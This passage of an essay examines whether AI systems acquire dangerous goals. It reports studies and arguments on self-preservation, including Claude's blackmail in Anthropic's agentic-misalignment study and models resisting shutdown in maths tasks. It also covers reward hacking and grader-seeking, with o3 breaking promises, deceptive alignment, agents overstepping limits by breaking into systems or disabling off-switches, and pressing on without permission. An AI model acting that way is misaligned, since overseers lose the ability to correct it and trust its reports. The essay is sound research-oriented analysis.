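The claim about motivation is the most doubtful of the three. *Internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists accepted or leaned towards realism. Only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45 per cent rejected or leaned against it.

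Dung argues that people wouldn't be safe even if a strict form of internalism were true. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and never feel inclined to follow it. They say that he would be using moral words without really making moral judgments. An internalist could say the same about an AI that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone.

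The system in the table predicts carbon dioxide levels and deaths equally well whichever way it ranks the plans, so a moral mistake in the ranking would not make its predictions worse. This weakens a reply that a moral realist might make, that a brilliant mind would no more get morality wrong than believe that 2 + 2 = 5. An engineer who believed that 2 + 2 = 5 would make wrong predictions, and her bridges would fall down.

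A moral realist can still hold that moral truth would motivate any mind that fully understood it. This would contradict the thesis unless a mind could be extremely intelligent without that understanding, which Bostrom thinks is possible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, and Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be superb at planning. An AI system could likewise be irrational or wicked and still be very good at killing people.

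An AI that followed objective morality would not necessarily protect human beings either. Müller and Cannon remark that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it. A moral realist who wants reassurance about human survival has to show both that the AI would act on moral truth and that those arguments are wrong.

### The Evolutionary Origin of Values

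Heylighen argues that no intelligence able to cope with the real world could keep its knowledge separate from its values. His example is chess, where a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe, and real life offers far more choices. An agent therefore needs some way to pick out what is relevant, as Jaeger also argued, and animals do this using values such as avoiding pain.

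Language models have no bodies to protect, but they learn from human writing which next steps are plausible, and Heylighen thinks they absorb human values in the process. A model completing the phrase "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "wrong" or "evil". He puts the chance that a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production will suggest using human flesh at zero, because nothing in its training makes that plausible, except perhaps discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment. He adds that forcing a model to maximise one quantity would bring back the original problem, since it would have to search through endless possibilities without the values that had narrowed its search.

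This is a good reason to expect that a language model told to reduce carbon dioxide will produce plans involving forests long before plans involving mass killing. It doesn't follow that intelligence needs humane values. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible sequence of moves, and AlphaZero learned its shortcuts solely by training to win. A system needs some way to identify what is relevant to its goal, but chess shows that the goal itself can provide it.

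Heylighen's own discussion of misuse also suggests that a language model's knowledge doesn't determine its values. He says that developers must train models to refuse requests from terrorists and criminals, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and that users can sometimes get around these guardrails. The guardrails would be unnecessary if every model that knew how to make a bomb were also unwilling to explain it.

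Dung finds further evidence in reinforcement learning, which developers can use to train a system to excel at almost any reward function, even one as trivial as a video-game score, as long as rewards aren't too rare. He leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If only certain rewards could produce such broad ability, Heylighen would be partly right, but he would still need to show that murderous goals were ruled out.

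### An agent that does better by changing its goal

An agent can also have non-moral reasons to change its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximiser that realises its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but the programmers know it would have no reason to keep the promise once the danger had passed. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes its code easier for them to inspect.

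A system whose goal is to make paperclips could have reason to change that goal if doing so made it more likely to be kept running. Suppose it would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if kept running with its original goal, but the chance of that is only 20 per cent. Its expected output is 200 tonnes. With a new goal it would make only 500 tonnes if kept running, but the chance rises to 90 per cent. Its expected output is then 450 tonnes, so changing the goal is the better choice even by the standard of the original goal.

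The paper gives three conditions that would usually have to hold for an agent to change its goal. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its goal. Which goal it ends up with then depends partly on its intelligence, because a less intelligent agent would miss the opportunity to change.

Miller and colleagues present this as a counterexample only to the version of the thesis on which any intelligence can go with any goal in every environment. They accept that almost any pairing could exist in some environment. An AI far more powerful than any other agent is the one best placed to wipe people out, and they say the full thesis applies to it because it has no need to please anyone.

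The example still offers some practical hope, because by the time the system is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But it would have served its old goal better by only pretending to change, so people would need a reliable way to check that the change was real. A system whose terminal goal was human extinction would also have less to gain from such a bargain, because a compromise that keeps humanity alive leaves its goal unmet, while one that yields half the paperclips still partly meets the paperclip maker's goal.

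### What the lack of drives changes

A woman whose parents had raised her to care only about counting sand would soon get hungry, bored and lonely. These motives would compete with the counting and might lead her to give it up. Heylighen thinks evolved minds usually work this way, with many motives that hold one another in check, so none easily drives the animal to extremes. A machine without drives has no such checks unless people provide substitutes, for example by training it on human writing. In this respect, the lack of drives makes it easier for a system to have a strange goal.

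A lack of drives could make an AI's strange goal easier to change. Heylighen says language models' preferences lack the bodily basis that makes animal values persist. Dung suggests that a paperclip maximiser's goal might be like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. But a person who stops breathing soon suffers, and nothing comparable happens to a machine that stops making paperclips.

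But other things can keep a machine's goal from changing. A chess program keeps trying to win because nobody has changed its code. A system that plans ahead may also have a reason to protect its goal, which Arbital explains with a story about Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it. By the same reasoning, a system with the goal of killing people would resist any change that made it kind. It wouldn't need a drive to do this, but it would have to understand how its goals might change and be able to prevent it.

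ChaosGPT had no such protection, because its user could delete the goal, but a goal that training had built into a network's connections would be harder to find and remove.

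## How human training can produce goals that people did not intend

A user gave ChaosGPT its destructive goal. A system could also acquire a harmful goal that nobody asked for, even if people carried out every step of its training. Developers choose the data, the tasks and the scoring rule, but they don't write a goal into the network, and different goals can produce the same score.

### Scoring rules that leave something out

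Suppose developers want the carbon dioxide system to lower the amount of the gas in the air, so they train it in a simulation and reward it when the readings on a set of sensors fall. At some point the system tries moving the sensors into a forest, where the air contains less carbon dioxide during the day. The readings fall, the system gets its reward, and training strengthens whatever led it to move the sensors. Training has worked as designed, but the developers chose a reward that the system can earn without lowering the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

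*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four games whose rules contained loopholes of this kind. In one, the score was a stand-in for the real aim, and in another the model could tamper with its own reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems also exploit loopholes in ordinary work, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or by playing down faults in their results.

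These results support the conclusion that people can write a scoring rule and then train a system to do things they would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Cheating doesn't show that the system has the score as its goal. It may have learned a trick that happened to raise its score, and might keep using the trick where it no longer does so.

### The coin at the end of the level

Developers can end up with the wrong goal even when they get the scoring rule right. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and picks up a coin. The agent got 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

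Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often without the coin. Its training could not have prevented this, because two quite different goals had earned the same reward:

| Goal | Reward with the coin at the end | Reward with the coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Reach the end of the level | 10 | 0, unless the coin is on the way |

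An agent that reaches the end of the level without the coin has played well, but towards a result nobody wanted. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, as distinct from a failure of skill, such as dying or getting stuck.

An agent that has learned an unintended goal can still achieve the intended one by chance, which can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels after the coin had moved, which looks like partial success. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, and the researchers thought the small difference might come only from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

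More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

That remedy is easy once someone has noticed that the coin is always at the end of the level. The carbon dioxide system's developers might not notice a similar pattern in their simulations. Every plan that scored well may also have left everyone alive, because nobody had simulated a plan that killed people. A system whose only goal was to lower carbon dioxide would then have earned the same scores as one that also had the goal of keeping people alive. The developers could add simulations of plans that lower carbon dioxide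 but kill people, but they would first have to think of such plans.

Researchers are trying to predict which goal an agent will learn in such cases. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features strongly influenced what the agents did there.

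CoinRun is weaker evidence about goals than people sometimes suggest. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, the agent never learned to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, so it didn't prefer the end to the coin. In the 2023 experiment, the standard agent also stayed stuck in a spot from which a differently trained agent went back for the coin. "Run right" is terminal only in the thin sense that the agent doesn't do it as a means to anything else, and it may be closer to a habit than to a goal.

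The experiment also challenges Butlin's theory that a reinforcement learner's goal is whatever its training rewarded. The developers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but it behaved as though they had rewarded it for reaching the end of the level. A learner's training history can therefore fit several goals, and only its behaviour in new situations shows which one it has.

### Networks that search for plans

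A system that made the same kind of mistake but could plan would be more dangerous than the CoinRun agent, because it would find a way out when it got stuck. Hubinger and colleagues describe how this could come about in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). By an *optimiser* they mean a system that searches through options for one that scores well by some standard. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for a network that gets high scores. The network it finds is usually not one, but it could be, and they call it a *mesa-optimiser* if it is. The argument runs as follows:

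1. When the training tasks are varied enough, a network can't store a separate response to each situation.
2. A network that works out its own plans may then score better than one that relies on fixed habits.
3. Such a network needs a standard for comparing plans.
4. Training doesn't copy the developers' scoring rule into the network. It keeps any standard that leads to high scores on the training tasks.
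5. So the network may plan skilfully for something other than what the developers were scoring.

Evolution offers a precedent, since it produced people who can plan, and who use contraception.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, *deceptive alignment*. If the network's standard concerns the long-term future, and the network understands that it is in training and expects low scores to lead to changes in its connections, it has a reason to score well during training, much as Gandhi had a reason to refuse the pill. Good behaviour would then be an instrumental goal that protected a different terminal one, and the developers would see the same high scores as from an honest system.

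This argument is about what training could produce, and its second step is the least certain. A network might need only a large collection of habits that together cover most situations. Current language-model agents do search in a loose sense, since they write out possible plans and pick one, but they mostly pick the plan that fits the user's instruction, which people can change. It is harder to tell whether training has also given them a standard that stays the same when the instructions change.

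### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model could earn high scores on nearly every task by following the standard "do whatever gets a high score". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this standard in language models. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what the *grader*, the automated process that scores its output, rewards.

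The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling a model in its prompt that the grader likes something different doesn't work well either, because it may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. They gave it extra training on invented news articles, papers and textbooks in which, for example, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in computer code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy of the same model on documents in which these preferences were the other way round. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their summary of the work on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives the measure:

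grader gap = how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader likes it − how often it uses that style when it believes the grader dislikes it

If a model uses the style 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, its gap is 60 percentage points, which means it follows the grader. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero.

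They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed much less. The training had apparently made the model more responsive to the grader, rather than more obedient in general.

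Their most striking test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believing the grader rewards finishing | Believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
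|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of these documents, so the ones about finishing tasks hardly changed its behavior. Nearly all the difference comes from the copy that believed the grader was rewarding honesty. That copy kept its promises, but apparently because it expected a reward.

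Two checks suggest that the measure detects something real. Højmark and colleagues trained models to flatter the user, the grader or the leadership, and on short programming tasks each model's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter. They also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

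The effect may not be general. In December 2026, the LessWrong user vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Also, the o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures are weak evidence of how the released model behaves.

Where reward-seeking does occur, it is an inherited goal that the developers didn't choose and that can work against them. The experiment can't show whether the goal is terminal, because Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish between a model that pursues the grader's approval as an end in itself and one that pursues it to protect some other objective. The difference matters for human survival. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward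 on its current task. Such a system has little use for a plan lasting decades, although Højmark and colleagues warn that it might try to seize control of the reward process. A system that seeks approval only to protect another goal might behave well for years and then stop once the grader could no longer affect it.

Reward-seeking is also harder to train away than the mistake in CoinRun. Developers can correct that mistake by moving the coin away from the end of the level, so that going to the end no longer earns the reward. They can't separate reward-seeking from reward in the same way, because a reward-seeking model aims to do whatever the grader rewards. If they penalise the model for lying, it may learn only that this grader penalises lies.

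### How unrewarded traits spread

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen traits that aren't part of the scoring rule. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait's average value. The basic idea is that a trait becomes more common if attempts that show it tend to receive more reward than those that don't.

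Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at various tasks, and in 20 of them it presses on past an obstacle without asking permission. Of those 20 attempts, 12 succeed. Of the other 80, only 32 succeed. The habit therefore appears in 20 per cent of all attempts but in 12 of the 44 successful ones, or 27 per cent. If training makes the next version of the agent resemble the successful attempts, the habit has spread although nobody rewarded it. With the same advantage in each round, it would appear in about 94 per cent of attempts after ten rounds. (Real training procedures adjust a network less directly than this.)

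*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first tested the equation on a very simple simulated learner. Every run used the same reward rule and varied only how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. Traits spread when they correlated with good actions and declined when they correlated with bad ones, and the equation closely matched these changes. Later tests used small language models.

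In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It separates the training pressures that change a trait, so that developers can measure which of them makes an unwanted trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, for a fixed amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis about reward-seeking from a simple mathematical model. For example, across ten different games, running to the right might help in one, while working out what earns points and doing it helps in all ten.

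Varied training can break accidental links, as it did in CoinRun with the link between the coin and the right-hand edge. It can't break the link between the grader and the reward, because that link is present in every environment. A developer who adds variety to prevent goals based on accidental links might therefore encourage a goal based on the grader.

These results also qualify the comparison with domestication. Boudry and Friederich are right that people control which AI systems get copied, but a breeder who selects for one trait can get others along with it. The results don't show that these unintended traits are terminal goals. Rarely asking permission is a bad habit, and it becomes dangerous only if the agent also has a goal that makes the forbidden action useful.

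### Are models' preferences stable?

If training gave models terminal goals, their choices should be somewhat consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested for this by repeatedly asking language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then checking how well a single scale of values could account for all the answers. No such scale fits someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Larger models' answers fit a single scale better than smaller models' did. Some of the scales included values that no developer would have asked for, such as weighting people's lives differently depending on their country.

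Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell object to this kind of evidence in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that the preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question, and that trying to steer models with prompts has erratic effects. They argue that a researcher who uses only one format may mistake an effect of that format for a property of the model.

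The critics have the better case on whether such answers reveal terminal goals. A terminal goal should stay the same when a question is reworded. Even perfectly consistent answers could come from playing a role, since a good novelist can answer a questionnaire consistently as one of her characters. But if models' answers do become more consistent as the models grow, the inconsistency of today's models may not be a permanent reason to think that language models can't have goals.

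### Imitating a wish to survive

A model can act as if it wanted to survive even if it was never selected for survival. In pretraining, it learns to continue human writing, in which people mostly try to stay alive. Some of that writing is fiction about computers that resist being switched off, so a model that predicts it well must learn how those computers behave. If someone then asks the model to play an office AI and shows it an email about its own shutdown, resistance is one plausible continuation. Drexler's "contingent agency" includes this kind of imitation.

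A motive of this kind belongs to a role the AI is playing, so unlike hunger, it should come and go as the story changes. But it can cause harm, because a threat made in character still reaches its victim.

A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how hard it is to identify an AI system's motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown.

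In the full study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers and separated two possible motives for causing harm. In some versions of the test, the company's new direction conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, but nobody planned to replace the model. In others, the company planned to replace the model, but their goals did not conflict. Either motive alone was enough to make some models cause harm. When the researchers removed both, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

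In the versions with only a conflict of goals, the model seems to have followed an instruction too far. The company was abandoning the model's task, and the harmful act was a means to completing it. This resembles the literal carbon dioxide system, which gains no reason to stop when its operators change their minds. The versions with only a threat of replacement are harder to explain this way, because the model's assigned goal wasn't in danger. The model's behavior in them would fit a terminal goal of survival, but it could also be playing a character, since the researchers had supplied a threat, a secret and very little else, as a thriller writer would.

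Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of runs in which it stated that it was a test. If it had only been trying to give the testers the drama they seemed to want, it would probably have used blackmail more often when it stated that the situation was a test. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a character in a story also believes that events are real, and the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. The experiment supports the claim that models can treat survival or a task as a reason to harm people, but it doesn't show that either was a terminal goal.

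### Tests of shutdown

In what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment of resistance to shutdown so far, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) used a much plainer setting, with no villain or secret. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

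The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. As Thorstad remarks, this isn't very surprising, since their instructions were to finish the problems and nothing suggested that the shutdown had any other purpose than to interrupt them. Schlatter and colleagues then made the instructions clearer:

- With an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4.
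- When the instruction added that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs.
- When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the remaining resistance came from ambiguity. A model given a task and warned about a shutdown has to guess which matters more to the user, and may not know how to comply. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the researchers told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system.

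That last result is strong evidence against a survival drive in these models. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted harder when told it was about to be wiped out. Instead, the news made the request clearer, and the models complied. The better explanation of most of the original results is that the models were following an instruction to finish the problems and gave it more weight than the researchers expected. While a model did this, staying in operation was an instrumental goal.

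A threat of replacement led some models to blackmail in Anthropic's story but made others cooperate during the maths problems. A fixed desire to survive should show up in both sets of experiments. Because the behaviour depended so much on the setting, the models seem more likely to have been playing a role in the story and interpreting their instructions in the maths problems.

Grok 4 still resisted in most runs after a fairly clear instruction to allow the shutdown, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the resistance. People who operate powerful systems also won't always word their orders perfectly. But Thorstad gives other reasons not to draw conclusions about catastrophe. The models could do no serious harm in these tests, the results come from a single task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some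 situations, but thinks it is a large step from there to systems that would resist it when their actions threatened humanity.

Real incidents so far also point to the pursuit of tasks rather than survival. Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In an assessment that September, Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly.

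## How a harmless terminal goal can conflict with human survival

The Claude models that broke into outside computers did so only as a means of completing tests. An AI system could threaten human survival in the same way, without any goal that concerns people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

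Curing cancer is a good goal, and the system could achieve it without hurting anyone, so any conflict with human survival would come from the means it chose. One example of a harmful plan is a weak argument by itself, since a capable system would have thousands of gentler plans to choose from. The argument from instrumental convergence is more general, because some means are useful for almost any goal, and several of them could bring a capable system into conflict with people.

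### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His opening example, which Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, is a robot that plays chess. Omohundro predicts that, unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. No programmer has to add this behaviour, because a robot that is switched off wins no games and one with more computers can examine more moves.

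Omohundro's "drives" are only tendencies that follow from having a goal, so he could agree with the sceptics that the chess robot has nothing like hunger or fear. To answer him, they would have to show that the robot doesn't really pursue its goal, or that resisting shutdown wouldn't help it win.

Bostrom restated the argument in 2012 with five instrumental goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present terminal goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining resources. He says an artificial agent that places no value on survival for its own sake may still have a reason to survive, because it can do more for its goal if it is still around. A software agent could accept deletion, though, if an exact duplicate would carry on its work.

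People can get in the way of an agent with a harmless terminal goal because they might switch it off or change its goal, and because they use matter and energy that it could use. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only terminal goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as that led to more digits, and destroy them as soon as it expected destroying them to lead to more.

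### The coffee robot

Russell's version is the simplest. As Tarsney reports it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot is certain to bring the coffee if it stays on, but there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent, so a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee will disable it.

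The robot protects itself so that it can deliver the coffee, not because it fears death. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, a system is still working in nearly all the futures in which it achieves its goal. If being destroyed got the coffee delivered sooner, the robot would let itself be destroyed.

### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They divide the world into regions and give the agent a stock of resources, meaning anything that makes more actions possible, such as energy, matter or technology. At each step, the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. These actions change the regions and may use up or produce resources. The agent also has a scoring rule for each region, which it applies to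 the final state of the world:

total score = score of region 1 + score of region 2 + ... + score of the last region

The agent chooses the sequence of actions with the highest total. It has no drives and exists outside the world, so it doesn't need to protect itself.

Suppose the agent gives one region the same score whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every one of its best plans still includes taking resources from the region if it can gain more resources there than it uses to get them, and if those resources let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region a little, if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

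In the carbon dioxide example, one region could be the atmosphere and another the land where people live. Suppose the system scores one point for each part per million that it removes from the air. Using only empty land, it can bring the level down from 420 to 350, which scores 70. If it also takes over farms, towns and power stations for its machines, it can reach 280, which scores 140. Its choice then depends on how many points its goal gives for leaving the inhabited land as it is:

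| Points for leaving the land as it is | Total if it leaves the land | Total if it takes the land | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 140 | Take it |
| 50 | 120 | 140 | Take it |
| 100 | 170 | 140 | Leave it |

The system would also leave the land alone if it had nothing to gain there, for example because machines on empty land could reach 280 by themselves. Some critics expect this to be the usual case, since space contains far more energy and matter than the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with plenty of resources elsewhere could still take ours if it would gain more than it used up in taking them. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it typically holds about 100 million joules more. This is a good reply for a goal that always benefits from more energy, but not for one that the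 system can fully achieve without our land.

An agent that cares about a region in some way may still harm the people there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose it values a region that reads 0000 but not an inhabited one that reads 1011. It burns all four of the inhabited region's digits and uses the energy to turn the other row into 1111. If it also valued the inhabited region, it would want to fill that with 1s too, even if the people there liked it as it was. Similarly, a system that valued inhabited land only for its trees might replace a town with a forest.

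The theorems apply to a perfect planner in a world divided into separate regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their results may reveal little about which plans a limited, real system would find. Real regions also affect one another directly. For instance, people burn fuel, so the carbon dioxide system would have a reason to interfere with them even if it didn't need their land.

### What the argument requires

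The agent in the model always carries out the best plan for its goal. A system that only describes plans and lets people decide whether to use them doesn't act on its goal in this way.

The system must also plan far enough ahead for its preparations to help it reach its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If she stopped to gather resources or improve her own intelligence, the milk would arrive later. By contrast, a system with a century to lower carbon dioxide could spend the first ten years building factories and still succeed.

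The conflict also arises only if the goal has no effective limit on its scope, and a limit in the goal's wording may not be effective. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them, then gather more resources to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing by using more resources and has no better use for its time, it never has a reason to stop. The carbon dioxide system could likewise reach 280 parts per million and keep building sensors to make sure. Developers could set a budget or have the agent accept any plan that is good enough, an idea Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that Simon's idea is safe by itself, because building another powerful AI to do the job might also count as good enough.

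To threaten human survival, the system also has to be able to defeat humanity. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only while trade brings it more than force would. Some critics argue that an intelligent system would trade with people rather than attack them, because cooperation is useful for almost any goal. Their argument is reassuring about a system much weaker than humanity, but not about one that could take what it wanted at little risk. Even a system that could defeat humanity might not kill anyone. Clark points out that it could instead keep people from interfering by influencing them or making itself indispensable, and that its choice would depend on the downsides of each method.

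### Systems with more than one goal

Drexler limits instrumental convergence to systems that act on final goals. Thorstad also notes that AI systems may not be well described as optimising goals, but his main objection doesn't depend on this. He argues that defenders of instrumental convergence conflate three claims: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. In his work on shutdown, he adds that an action that serves one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals as a whole. Heylighen similarly objects that the thesis assumes an agent with one overriding goal, whereas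 agents with many values have to compromise.

Having many goals helps to explain why a person sent for coffee doesn't fight everyone who gets in the way, but it doesn't by itself make a system safe. A system that cared about carbon dioxide, rainfall and coral reefs could be just as indifferent to people as one that cared only about carbon dioxide. To be safe, a system has to value people enough to outweigh what it could gain by harming them.

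Thorstad calls a severe lack of such concern "catastrophic underweighting", and thinks minor failures in today's systems provide far too little evidence for it. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives. A chat is weak evidence of how a system would act with real power, but this one shows that a model can bring moral concerns to a task even when the instruction leaves them out. That makes Russell's cancer story less likely for systems of this kind, though still possible.

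### Gallow's random desires

Bostrom thinks people could predict some of a superintelligence's instrumental goals while knowing almost nothing about its terminal ones. Gallow tests this by supposing that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking which choices those desires would favour. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't think becoming one is worth the time or the risk of failure.

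In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that she is biased towards actions with more certain results, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose someone offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a nine-in-ten chance that she wants a later prize most and will therefore wait on the first day.

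A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, Sia will often be more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gaining resources, and concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default.

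Tarsney's analysis is more favourable to the idea that survival is useful for most goals. Survival leaves an agent with at least as many options as destruction, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Gallow allows Sia to care about the choices themselves, so she might prefer dying to surviving and doing nothing, even if the rest of the world turned out the same. The carbon dioxide system has no such preference because its goal concerns only the air, so Tarsney's reasoning fits it better.

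Clark replies to Gallow that a goal that takes time can directly create a need to survive. If removing the carbon dioxide takes forty years and nobody else will finish the job, a shutdown in year ten leaves it unfinished, whatever is true of random goals. Clark concedes that this shows only that the system has an incentive to avoid shutdown, not that it will act on it. Gallow's argument is strongest against people who predict disaster without knowing anything about a system's goals, and less useful when people know the goal and can work out which means would serve it.

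### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

Omohundro and Bostrom also expect a rational agent to protect its terminal goals from change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They argue that it requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it doesn't violate this requirement.

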